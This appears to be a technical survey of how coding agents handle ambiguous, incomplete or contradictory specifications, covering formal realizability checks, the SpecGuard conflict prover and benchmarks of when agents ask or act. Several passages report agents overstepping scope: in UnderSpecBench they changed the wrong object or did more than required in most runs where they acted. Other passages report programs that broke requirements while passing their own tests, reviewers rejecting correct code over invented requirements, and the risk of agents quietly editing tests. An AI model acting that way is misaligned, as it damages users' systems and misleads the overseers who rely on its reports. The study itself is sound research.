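The first two programs satisfy the description, and the second also passes the test that expects [1,3]. But if the project has the test that expects [3,2,1], every program either violates the description or fails the test. Reversing the list violates the description because it changes the order, and the other two programs fail the test.

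A single program that satisfies every requirement shows that the requirements do not contradict each other. But if every program the agent has written breaks a requirement, the task may still be possible. In the task about repeated graph connections, all 20 programs failed the visible example because they were based on the same misreading. To guard against this, the agent can write a program that passes the test the others failed, then check whether any reasonable reading of the description allows what that program does.

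### Running checks instead of asking for a verdict

An agent can run the tests, but deciding whether a program satisfies the description takes judgment, and language models have been unreliable at it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked whether the code met the requirement. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected between 26 and 62 percent of the correct programs, depending on the benchmark and the prompt. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent when it only had to answer yes or no, and 59 percent when it also had to explain its answer. In about 14 percent of the explanations for wrong rejections, the models had added a requirement that was not in the text. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may judge better.

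Such errors can make an ambiguous task look contradictory. Suppose a model rejects 59 percent of correct programs and its errors are independent. Given two correct programs, it would reject both about a third of the time, and the agent would report a conflict that does not exist.

It is safer to turn each requirement into a check that a computer can run. For instance, "keeping the order" means it must be possible to get the output just by deleting items from the input. A few lines of code can test this, and for the input [1,2,2,3] would accept [1,2,3] and [1,3] but reject [3,2,1].

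### Consistency and realizability

An agent can prove that a task is impossible by reasoning about outputs instead of programs. It could try infinitely many programs, but each must return something for [1,2,2,3]. The test accepts only [3,2,1], and deleting items from [1,2,2,3] can't put 3 ahead of 1. Since no output satisfies both requirements, no program can satisfy them.

Engineers who write requirements as logical formulas have long used tools that search for such inputs. These tools check two different properties. Requirements are consistent if they can all hold together in at least one situation, and realizable if a system can satisfy them for every input it may receive. If R(x, y) means that output y satisfies every requirement on input x, then for a function without memory:

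consistent: for some x, there is a y such that R(x, y)

realizable: for every x, there is a y such that R(x, y)

A system with memory must also be able to keep responding correctly after any sequence of inputs.

*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes six teams of students who specified the software of a microwave oven. Only one team wrote requirements that a program could meet. Another team required the remaining cooking time to decrease while the oven is cooking, and to stay the same when the keypad is enabled and nobody is pressing a button. These two requirements passed a consistency check because both can hold when the oven is off, but no program can satisfy both while the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled.

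The same kind of clash occurs in professional work. In *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) formalized requirements for a NASA aircraft model. One requirement sets the gain of an actuator signal (the factor that multiplies it) to 0 when the command has failed permanently, and another sets the gain to 1 when a data link has failed. The two clash only when both failures occur together, so an agent that tests a few ordinary inputs would miss the problem. A rule for which requirement takes precedence would resolve it.

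Requirements can also be unrealizable because an assumption is missing. Suppose a function must return the largest item in a list. No output works for an empty list, so a realizability check fails. But the specification only needs to rule out empty lists or define what to return for them. The agent should ask about empty lists or state an assumption, not report a conflict.

*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes this problem in the requirements for a robot that helps people dress. In four of the six groups of requirements, the checker reported failures caused by missing assumptions about the robot's starting state. It also found a real conflict. One requirement requires the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there is ambiguity or risk, but two others require it to use several modes of communication before confirming.

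Some of the robot checks timed out, so they don't show whether those requirements contradict each other. Gacek and colleagues give an example of requirements that keep their algorithm running forever. A counter starts at any non-negative whole number, must fall by one at every step and must never go below zero. No counter can do this indefinitely, but a check of any fixed number of steps passes because the counter can start high enough to last that long.

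### Conflicts between calls and between readings

More recent tools have a language model translate the request into formulas. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, defines a conflict as an input or sequence of inputs for which every possible output breaks at least one requirement. The system searches separately for open choices, where two different outputs both satisfy every requirement.

One request in the study is both ambiguous and impossible. A shop wants a function that calculates what a customer pays. Shipping is free for carts of $50 or more, and adding items to the cart must never lower the charge. A $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, but a $50.00 cart costs $50.00. Either price is acceptable on its own, so the conflict appears only when the two prices are compared. The request also leaves open how to round half a cent. The agent should report the pricing conflict and either ask about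 the rounding or state how it rounds.

Three Claude models wrote this function, and each broke a rule. One charged for shipping at $50.00, one lowered the shipping fee just below the threshold, and one let the total fall. Each program passed all the tests its own model had written, which numbered between 134 and 745. The requirement-by-requirement check is designed to detect this pattern.

Shashank then planted a conflict in each of nine further tasks, and all three models resolved each conflict the same way. In eight of the nine, their programs gave identical answers on every run tested. One task asked for a function that shows the last four digits of a card number but never more than a quarter of the digits. On a 12-digit number, all three programs showed three digits. Comparing their outputs would not have revealed the conflict, so an agent should check every requirement even when its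 sampled programs agree.

A task is impossible only if its requirements conflict under every reasonable reading. In one of the nine tasks, a gift card has a $500 cap, and any load of $100 or more earns a $5 bonus. The function must reject a load that would take the card over the cap. If the bonus does not count as part of the load, the function must accept $495.01 on an empty card, and the bonus then takes the balance over the cap, to $500.01. If the bonus counts, the function rejects the load and breaks no rule. Shashank planted this as a conflict, but the request is ambiguous because the second reading is reasonable and satisfies every rule. The agent should ask whether the bonus counts towards the cap.

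For short tasks, formal checking may not find more problems than a capable model finds unaided. Shashank ran FCP on 20 HumanEvalComm problems and on three rewrites of each, one ambiguous, one inconsistent and one incomplete. FCP finished its review of 53 of the 60 rewrites and backed a question with a formal result on 34 of them. When told to ask before coding, the same model without tools asked about 56 of the 60 rewrites and only one of the 20 originals. The formal search mainly added evidence, such as a specific call that shows the problem.

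### Finding the requirements that clash

To write a conflict report, the agent has to find the requirements that clash among possibly dozens of others. Such a set is called an unsatisfiable core, which *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines as a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold, even without the others. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true, can often return a core directly.

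An agent can also find a core by removing requirements one at a time, putting each one back only if the remaining requirements no longer clash. Suppose the duplicates task has a second visible test, which expects [5] for the input [5].

| Requirement removed | Requirements left | Do they still clash? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | keep the order; test expecting [3,2,1]; test expecting [5] | yes | discard |
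| Keep the order | test expecting [3,2,1]; test expecting [5] | no | put back |
| Test expecting [3,2,1] | keep the order; test expecting [5] | no | put back |
| Test expecting [5] | keep the order; test expecting [3,2,1] | yes | discard |

The core is the order requirement and the test that expects [3,2,1]. The test's expected output violates the order requirement however the function treats repeated values, so the agent can leave the meaning of "remove duplicates" out of its report. A specification can have more than one core, so the agent should repeat the check after the user resolves the first conflict.

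Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use one solver to look for both ambiguity and contradiction. Their system has a language model translate each requirement into a formula several times. If the solver finds two translations of a requirement that differ in meaning, the system flags the requirement as ambiguous. The system then combines the requirements into one set of formulas, and if they cannot all hold, it returns a core, which is a subset of the formulas that contradict each other.

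The system flagged 12 of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine as ambiguous. In Hall and Eiers's example, translations of a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C differed on whether the endpoints were allowed. The requirements were consistent, so the study provides little evidence of how well the system finds real contradictions. The system also checks only whether all the formulas can hold in some state, so it could miss a clash like the one in the microwave.

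### How SpecGuard proves a conflict

The systems described so far mostly compare written requirements with each other. In a coding task, the clash is often between the description and a test. Biyani and Dvijotham built SpecGuard to prove such clashes before a coding agent starts work. It uses Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs. A language model plays three roles:

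1. The SpecAgent reads the description and explores the code, but it cannot see the tests. It writes a Lean program that returns the intended output for each input. If it could see a corrupted test, it might copy the error into this formal specification.
2. The TestAgent translates the tests into Lean, recording each test's setup, inputs and expected result. Its instructions forbid it to judge or repair them.
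3. The Certifier writes a connector, which is code that turns each test's inputs into inputs for the formal specification and compares the results. If it cannot represent a test faithfully, it has to mark that test as unsupported.

Lean then tries to prove the following statement:

there is no program f such that Spec(f) and Test(f)

Spec(f) means that f behaves as the formal specification says, and Test(f) means that f satisfies the formalized tests.

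In one task, the web framework Django should always print years with four digits, so the year 1 becomes 0001. Someone has changed a test to expect 001. The SpecAgent writes a function that adds leading zeros until the year has four digits, and the TestAgent records the expected value 001. The connector runs the function on the year 1 and gets 0001, which differs from 001. Lean confirms the mismatch by computing the result, so any program that agrees with the formal specification must fail the test.

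SpecGuard returns one of three verdicts. "Conflict" means the formal specification fails a test, with or without a complete Lean proof. "No conflict" means SpecGuard found no disagreement, which does not prove that a working program exists. "Inconclusive" means it could not decide.

The Lean proof covers only the formal versions of the description and the tests. The formal specification gives a single output for each input, so it captures only one reading of the description. If the duplicates task has a test that expects [1,3], a SpecAgent that cannot see the test will probably write a function that keeps the first copy. SpecGuard could then prove a conflict, even though dropping every repeated value satisfies both the description and the test. An agent could avoid this error by writing one formal specification for each reasonable reading and reporting a conflict only if the tests rule out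 all of them.

### Results on 349 altered tasks

Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks, each with a test altered in the style of ImpossibleBench. They measured false alarms on the same tasks with the original tests. For comparison, they had GPT-5.6 Sol inspect the code and tests and judge directly whether they conflicted with the description. They used the majority of five verdicts. All figures are percentages, and those for SpecGuard with Sol on the altered tasks are averages over three runs.

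| Method | Conflicts detected | Proved in Lean | Missed ("no conflict") | Inconclusive | False alarms on original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| SpecGuard with Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard with Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
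| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 60.2 | none | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

With Sol, SpecGuard declared 8.1 percent of the altered tasks free of conflict, compared with 39.8 percent for the judge. It did not detect more conflicts than the judge, but it often returned "inconclusive" on tasks the judge wrongly cleared, which is safer only if someone acts on that result. SpecGuard cost $0.26 per task, compared with $0.84 for the judge's five judgements.

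Biyani and Dvijotham also tried writing the specification in Python and running the tests against it. This method needed both the original and the altered test. With Sol, it detected 74.8 percent of conflicts. Given the same two versions, SpecGuard with Sol detected 73.9 percent and proved 67.0 percent. With Fable 5, SpecGuard detected 89.4 percent. An agent in the middle of a task would not have both versions, but people who build training tasks by altering tests do, and they can use them to check whether an alteration contradicts the description.

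The main difficulty is translating the task. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 wrong verdicts and traced 69 percent to the connector, 20 percent to the formal specification and 8 percent to the translation of the tests. They traced none to Lean's proof checking. Sol's runs produced a proof for 63 percent of tasks that depended only on explicit inputs, 25 percent of those that needed data stored in the project and 18 percent of those that needed a heavy algorithm.

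A proof can also rest on a bad translation. An expert read 60 of the certificates that SpecGuard had produced for altered tasks and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from Opus 5 and Fable 5 were faithful. In one bad case, the altered test expected an error, but the formal specification had no way to represent errors. The verdict was correct, but the connector returned "fails" regardless of what the test expected, so the proof had nothing to do with the test.

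Another model asked to check the translation can miss errors. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged formal specifications it had written for programming problems and accepted 49 of the 191 that failed on test cases. An agent should therefore run the formal specification on any examples in the description before relying on a proof.

SpecGuard also found some conflicts that nobody had planted. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 such conflicts from recent GitHub issues and pull requests by searching for phrases such as "wrong assertion" and checking each case by hand. With Sol, SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine cases, eight of them with Lean proofs, and no conflict in one. The other twelve were inconclusive. These cases may be easier than those an agent would meet, because somebody had already noticed the errors and the task descriptions drew on recorded evidence of what the developers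 intended.

### Altered tests that the description does not contradict

In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerns behaviour that the description never specifies.

Someone who trains an agent on such a task can easily mislabel it. Suppose the original project for the duplicates task has a test that expects [2,1] for the input [2,1,2], because the developers wanted to keep the first copy. Someone then changes the expected result to [1,2], which keeps the last copy. An agent that keeps the last copy meets every requirement it was given. If the trainer labels this task impossible, training will penalize the agent for a correct program.

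One of the 51 tasks comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its description covers the dimensions of matrices after a program stacks them side by side or on top of each other, but the altered test changes one number in the product of two matrices from 6 to 8. SpecGuard's formal specification described only the dimensions, so the connector could not represent the product, and SpecGuard correctly returned "inconclusive". An agent could still multiply the matrices itself, or see that the existing code returns 6 and that nobody asked for a change. It could then report that the test looks wrong, but it should base the report on the arithmetic or the code, not on the description.

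With Sol, SpecGuard returned "inconclusive" on 56.9 percent of runs on these 51 tasks and "conflict" on 39.9 percent. The scoring counts the conflict verdicts as successes because somebody had altered the tests. These tasks supply about one in ten of the conflicts counted as detected with Sol. But if the description leaves the behaviour open, a certificate can prove a conflict only by using something the SpecAgent added. The SpecAgent may have taken the behaviour from the existing code, which can be good evidence, or it may have guessed.

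Altering a specification does not always create a contradiction. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) describes an attempt to create conflicts between written requirements and unit tests for 200 short Python problems. After checking the meaning of each pair of requirements and tests and running code, the researchers kept verified conflicts for only 67 of them.

### The cost of flagging inconclusive tasks

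A verdict may be inconclusive because the description leaves the tested behaviour open or because SpecGuard failed to translate a clear requirement, so an inconclusive verdict does not show that the specification is underspecified. Users have to decide whether to let such tasks through.

With Sol, stopping only the tasks with a conflict verdict catches 57 percent of the conflicts and withholds 6 percent of the original tasks. Stopping the inconclusive tasks as well catches about 92 percent but withholds about 24 percent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 tasks, assuming 100 contain a conflict.

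| Rule for stopping a task | Conflicts caught, out of 100 | Sound tasks stopped, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge returns "conflict" | 60 | 21 |
| SpecGuard returns "conflict" | 57 | 54 |
| SpecGuard returns "conflict" or "inconclusive" | 92 | 216 |

Stopping tasks when the check is inconclusive catches 35 more conflicts but also withholds 162 more sound tasks, about five for each additional conflict. If only 10 of the 1,000 tasks contained a conflict, it would withhold about 50 more sound tasks for each additional conflict.

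Someone filtering a large pool of training tasks may accept that loss, because other tasks can replace the ones removed. A user who needs a particular program has no such substitute, so when the verdict is inconclusive, an agent should examine the disputed test more closely rather than stop.

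## Choosing between a question, a stated assumption and a report

An agent that has found an open choice or a conflict has to decide what to do about it. The decision depends on the type of defect, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone can answer a question.

### Looking for the answer in the project

The agent should search the project before asking the user. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to fill gaps from context and trusted sources, including file searches, and to ask the user only if they are still uncertain. For the duplicates task, the agent could read similar functions, the documentation and the code that will call the new function. If that code looks up every customer number in the returned list, dropping the repeated numbers would break it, which settles the choice.

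Usually the evidence is weaker and only changes the odds. In the earlier example of 20 sampled programs, 14 kept one copy of each repeated value and 6 dropped every repeated value, so suppose the agent gives the first reading a probability of 0.7. (Sampling can make an agent too confident, because a model may rarely write programs for the other reading.) The agent then finds a helper that keeps one copy of each tag on a web page. If such a helper is four times as likely in a project whose owner wants one copy as in one whose owner wants none, the probability rises to about 0.9:

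(0.7 × 4) ÷ (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.90

The helper is not an instruction, though. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, reports a similar rule that preferences a model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If the description says to drop every value that occurs more than once, the agent should do that even if the helper does something different.

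### Comparing expected costs

If the search finds nothing, the agent can compare what each response would cost on average. Let p be the probability of the likelier reading, W the cost of a wrong program that the user discovers late, C the cost of correcting a wrong assumption that the user catches early, and Q the cost of a question. The expected costs are:

silent guess: (1 − p) × W

stated assumption: (1 − p) × C

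question: Q

Suppose p is 0.7, a wrong program loses the user 60 minutes and a question takes 5. A silent guess loses the user an expected 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so asking is better. But if stating the assumption lets the user catch the error after losing only 10 minutes, the expected loss falls to 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes. The agent should then state its assumption and proceed.

The agent does not need a precise probability to choose. With these penalties, stating an assumption is better than asking a question when p is above 0.5, and asking is better than guessing silently when p is below about 0.92.

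The calculation does assume that the user reads the note. If the user catches a wrong assumption only with probability r, the expected cost of stating it becomes:

(1 − p) × (r × C + (1 − r) × W)

If the user misses half of the wrong assumptions, the expected time lost rises from 3 minutes to 10.5, and asking becomes the better choice. For stating the assumption to be better than asking, the user has to catch about 87 percent of wrong assumptions at p = 0.7, but only 20 percent at p = 0.9.

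A question can also stop work overnight if the user doesn't see it until morning, and that delay may matter more than the five minutes it takes to answer. In 2025, OpenAI suggested that models ask and start preliminary work at the same time where they can. A coding agent could build the likelier version of the function while it waits, since replacing a few lines later is easy.

### Actions that are hard to undo

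Now suppose the user wants the agent to run the function on a live table of customer records that has no backup. If the agent deletes every copy of a repeated record when it should have kept one, reconstructing the data takes 40 hours. Stating the assumption no longer helps, because the user reads the note only after the records are gone.

The agent can reduce the possible loss before it acts. OpenAI lists backups and dry runs among the precautions for irreversible steps. The table gives time lost in minutes, assuming that a backup takes 2 minutes to make and 20 to restore.

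| Task | Probability of the likelier reading | Act and state the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the function | 0.7 | 3 | 5 |
| Delete records without a backup | 0.7 | 720 | 5 |
| Delete records without a backup | 0.99 | 24 | 5 |
| Delete records after making a backup | 0.7 | 8 | 5 |
| Delete records after making a backup | 0.9 | 4 | 5 |

Without a backup, the agent should ask even when it is 99 percent sure.

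Coding agents have been poor at making this adjustment. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each task is modelled on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Each has 32 versions of its instruction, 2,208 in all, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify the object and how much damage a mistake could do. The project and the correct action stayed the same across all versions of a task. A program compared the project before and after each run to see what the agent had changed.

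Across five combinations of model and agent software, the agents acted in 65.5 percent of the low-damage cases and 64.0 percent of the high-damage ones. They responded slightly more to how clearly the instruction identified the object, acting 70.9 percent of the time when it named the object exactly and 59.5 percent when it used the vaguest description. Among the runs in which they acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9 percent with exact names to 8.6 percent with the vaguest descriptions.

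When an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 56 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the combination of model and agent. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent held back, the range was 27 to 46 percent. DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode agent had the most correct runs and would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only correct completions, but it also overstepped most often. It acted in 83 percent of runs and asked a question in 1.7 percent.

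The agents asked more questions as the object became less clear, but greater danger had little effect. Claude Code with the Haiku 4.5 model asked in 42 percent of low-damage runs and 47 percent of high-damage runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear object gives the agent something specific to ask, such as which of two branches is meant, whereas danger gives it nothing further to ask about. Danger should still matter when weighing the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking, because greater potential harm justifies a question at a lower level of doubt.

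How often a model asks also depends on the agent software. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex agent but only 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. The researchers guess that this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask.

These results come from fairly small or older models, running with confirmation prompts switched off. The possible damage also had only two levels, which differed only in the wording of the instruction, so an agent that inspected the project to judge the danger would have found the same files in both versions.

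### Deciding which requirement gives way

The response to a contradiction depends on who has the authority to drop or change a requirement.

Sometimes the specification already says which source prevails. If the description prevails over the tests, the agent should follow it, let the conflicting test fail and tell the user why. The Model Spec similarly ranks OpenAI's own rules above those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. Between instructions of equal rank, the later one prevails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this order fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version.

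Ranking people by authority often does not settle a conflict in a coding task, because the same user may have supplied both the description and the tests. The 2025 version also gave no authority to instructions in files or tool output unless a higher-ranking instruction granted it. Under that rule, tests have authority if the user writes "make all the tests pass", but not if the user merely leaves them in the project. Contradictory instructions may also mean that the user mistyped something, and OpenAI advised asking in that case before any action with significant consequences.

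If the specification leaves unclear which requirement takes priority but the user can settle it, the agent should ask. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much asking can help. The benchmark's 516 tasks take place in simulated everyday apps, such as email and shopping. A language model plays the user and has information that the agent can get only by asking.

When an agent reports that it cannot do a task as specified, the user may correct a fact, relax a requirement or change the task. In one task, the user wants an email forwarded to an address that does not exist. When the agent reports this, the user supplies the correct address and the agent can finish. In another, the user wants an alarm four days before a flight, but that time has already passed, so the user settles for two hours before the flight. In a third, the shopping app cannot attach a gift message to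 an order, so the user offers to place the order personally and has the agent request payment from a friend instead.

GPT-5.5 completed 61.8 percent of the infeasible tasks when the user answered, compared with 8.8 percent when the user refused to provide information. On underspecified tasks, the figures were 38.2 and 24.5 percent. An agent can sometimes guess correctly between open options, but it can rarely guess what the user would accept in place of an impossible request. The benchmark probably makes questions look more effective than they would be in a real project, because Chen and colleagues gave the user an acceptable alternative for every infeasible task, and a real user may not have one.

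The agent also has to use the answer properly. On the infeasible tasks, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 asked about 80 percent of the necessary questions, but Kimi completed only 41.2 percent of the tasks. Some agents in the study forgot earlier requirements after the user replied. A reply can also introduce a new conflict, so the agent should repeat its checks after each answer. In one task, the user first asks to return the last 32 orders from an account that has fewer, then corrects the number to four.

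If nobody can decide, the agent should stop and send a conflict report, along with any part of the work that does not depend on the decision. Suppose the user asked for the duplicates function and a command that loads lists from a file. The agent can finish the loading code, which will be the same however the user resolves the conflict over order. But if the task is to rename a database column and a conflict blocks the matching code change, renaming the column alone would break a working program. In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI similarly recommended saying what cannot be done, then following the remaining instructions if there is a way to proceed.

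An agent facing the same contradiction can therefore finish the program, ask a question or stop, depending on who can settle it. The agent may also have to stop when a task is underspecified. For example, if nobody can say which customer records to delete and the agent cannot make a backup, it should leave the records alone and report what it needs to know.

### What each message should contain

Chen and colleagues found agents that noticed a problem but asked about it so vaguely that the user could not help. Others asked several questions at once and applied the answers to the wrong ones. A useful question gives the alternatives and an input for which they differ. For the duplicates task, the agent could write:

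> Should a value that occurs twice appear once in the result, or not at all? For [1,2,2,3], the result would be [1,2,3] or [1,3]. I found nothing in the project that settles this. If it should appear once, I will keep the first copy.

The last sentence states an assumption about a smaller choice, so the user has only one question to answer. The user must also be able to answer it. Someone who does not program may know what the list is for but not how the code should store it.

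A note about an assumption should make a mistake easy to spot and correct:

> The function keeps one copy of each repeated value, so [1,2,2,3] becomes [1,2,3]. "Remove duplicates" could also mean dropping every value that repeats, which would give [1,3]. If you meant that, the condition to change is in `remove_duplicates`.

A note about an assumption helps only if the user reads it, so it belongs near the top of the agent's final message, not after a long list of edited files. If the user asked only for code, the agent can put the note in a comment. In an example from OpenAI, a developer wants a Python function translated into JavaScript, with no other text. The recommended answer assumes Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript outside a browser, instead of asking where the code will run. A comment in the first line of the code states the assumption. An agent can also record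 its assumption as a test.

If the project has the test that expects [3,2,1], the conflict report could read:

> The function cannot satisfy both the description and `test_order`. For [1,2,2,3], the test requires [3,2,1], but the description requires keeping the order, which puts 1 before 3. Either the expected result or the order requirement needs to change. If the test is right, should the function reverse the list or sort it from high to low? I have finished the file loader and have not changed the test.

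Asking about sorting avoids a second exchange if the user decides the test is right. The user learns from the final sentence what is ready to use and that the agent has not hidden the conflict by editing the test. If the problem is a missing table or library, the report should also include where the agent looked and any error message.

### Guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, posted on October 29, 2026, reorganised the company's guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Another is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model has done and what it is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that guesses without telling the user fails that standard, even if it guesses correctly.

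KIberblick reports that the new version tells the model to disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is expensive. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This agrees with the cost comparison because money sent to the wrong account may be hard to recover, even though the new details are probably genuine.

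Mowshowitz adds that the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. A coding agent could cover both readings of the duplicates task by adding a setting that chooses between them. This takes little work in a small function, but the user has to maintain an option that may never be needed.

Under the new version, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary, even if the task looks like a test or a training run. An agent that deletes a database without asking is therefore at fault even if the database is simulated. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects from a level that users cannot override to one that they can override explicitly. An explicit instruction to proceed without confirmation may therefore change which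 response a grader should expect.

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is Claude's Constitution. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the Constitution as emphasizing character and virtue, and thinks the October update widened the contrast. A grader can check fairly directly whether an agent disclosed its assumption or asked. Judging whether it showed good character in an ambiguous coding task takes more interpretation, and two graders may need worked examples to agree.

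Anthropic has also tried to avoid interrupting users too often. According to Ji and colleagues, the company reported that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts, and it presented an automatic mode as a response to the fatigue from repeated prompts.

### How often to ask

The case for asking questions often is that some information exists only in the user's head. In AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5 completed 12.8 percent of all tasks when it could get no answers and 78.1 percent when it had the user's information from the start. Asking also leaves the decision to the user, who will live with the result.

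But every question takes time, and users may stop paying attention. In 2025, OpenAI warned that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything. The 93 percent approval rate is consistent with that worry, but it would also be high if nearly all the proposed actions were sound. Permission prompts are also a special case because the user can dismiss them with a yes, while a question such as "Once, or not at all?" requires a choice.

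Asking more questions did not reliably help in AppWorld-UL either, where some agents asked more than others but completed fewer tasks. In completed tasks, agents had asked all the necessary questions, and 80 to 91 percent of the questions they asked were necessary. In failed tasks, they had asked only 37 to 40 percent of the necessary questions.

An agent can limit interruptions by asking only about the choices that matter most. Suppose a task has ten open choices, and the agent is 70 percent sure of each. Two of them would take 60 minutes each to correct if wrong, even if the agent had stated its assumption in a note, and the other eight would take 5 minutes each. If each question takes five minutes, asking about all ten takes 50 minutes, while stating assumptions for all ten leads to an average of 48 minutes of corrections. Asking about the two that take longest to correct and stating assumptions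 for the other eight takes 22 minutes on average.

The user can also decide in advance when the agent should ask. OpenAI's 2025 guidance calls for an agreed scope covering what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. For a coding project, the user might let the agent choose names and handle edge cases but require it to ask before changing stored data.

In UnderSpecBench, agents did more than the task required in 60 to 77 percent of runs on shared systems, such as those that route traffic or allocate computing capacity, and in at most 38 percent of runs on other kinds of task. Ji and colleagues consider full autonomy reasonable when a task changes one self-contained object, but recommend keeping a person involved when it changes a shared system.

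## How coding agents respond to unclear and impossible tasks

Coding agents often write a program when they should ask a question or report a conflict in the specification. How often this happens depends on the defect, the wording of the instructions and whether the agent has an easy way to stop. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that deliberately introduce defects into sound tasks, because the original tasks have known right answers.

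### The same problems with different defects

In 2024, Wu and Fard used HumanEvalComm to compare how models respond to ambiguous, inconsistent and incomplete problems. They rewrote each of the 164 problems in HumanEval in all three ways and added 270 versions that combine two defects. The prompt let the model either write code or ask clarifying questions. More than 60 percent of the responses were code, and for most models the share of correct programs fell by 35 to 52 percent.

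Models asked more and better questions about incomplete descriptions than about ambiguous or inconsistent ones, but wrote fewer correct programs from them. The way Wu and Fard made the versions probably explains part of this. An incomplete version lacks information the tests depend on. An ambiguous version usually gives the right requirement next to a wrong one, and an inconsistent version mostly keeps the right text and changes the examples. A model that ignores the examples can therefore pass the tests without telling the user about the conflict.

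Wu and Fard also gave ChatGPT 3.5 a separate step for finding questions, which raised the share of responses that contained questions by almost 60 percentage points. But every description in that measure has a defect, so a model that always asked questions would score 100 percent.

In 2025, Larbi and colleagues compared the same three kinds of defect. GPT-4 introduced the defects, five researchers checked them, and seven models wrote code from the altered problems. The tests came from the original problems. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems that GPT-4 and the three larger open models solved on the first attempt.

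| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 71.3 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 9.1 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 |

Scores on the contradictory versions are very low, but they are a poor measure of how well the models handled the conflict, because a correct report of the conflict would also have failed the tests. The share of programs that ran without an error is more useful. For GPT-4 it was 95 percent on these versions, and with those programs a user would have seen no crash to suggest that anything was wrong.

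On MBPP, GPT-4 solved 39 percent of the original problems, 16 percent of the ambiguous versions, 10 percent of the incomplete ones and 8 percent of the contradictory ones. Incompleteness lowered the score more than ambiguity did, but the reverse was true on HumanEval, so neither is consistently worse.

Larbi and colleagues also had the models sort 300 altered descriptions by type of defect, with 100 of each type. They scored the sorting with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for guessing. GPT-4 did best, with 0.55 on HumanEval and 0.45 on MBPP. Most models classified contradictions best and ambiguities worst. When the models were asked to explain what was wrong, almost all their explanations were unclear or irrelevant.

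Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring whether models confuse the two defects. But it tests whether a model can choose the right label from a list, and a model that can do so may still miss the same defect during a coding task. The models tested are also several generations old.

### Asking for information during the work

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on larger tasks. HiL-Bench has 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD, a collection of questions to answer by querying a database. Human annotators put three to five "blockers" into each task, 1,131 in all. Of these, 42 percent are missing information, 36 percent ambiguous requests and 22 percent contradictions. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but the task doesn't specify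 how short a quick stop is.

The agent can question a simulated user, a language model that has the answer to each blocker. If a question targets a blocker, the simulated user returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

Agents can find many blockers only by exploring the project or the database. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the blockers in the database questions when it could open the databases, but 11 percent when it could only read the questions. An agent that checks a specification only before starting work would therefore miss most blockers. Removing database access reduced detection least for contradictions, because the conflicting statements often both appear in the task description.

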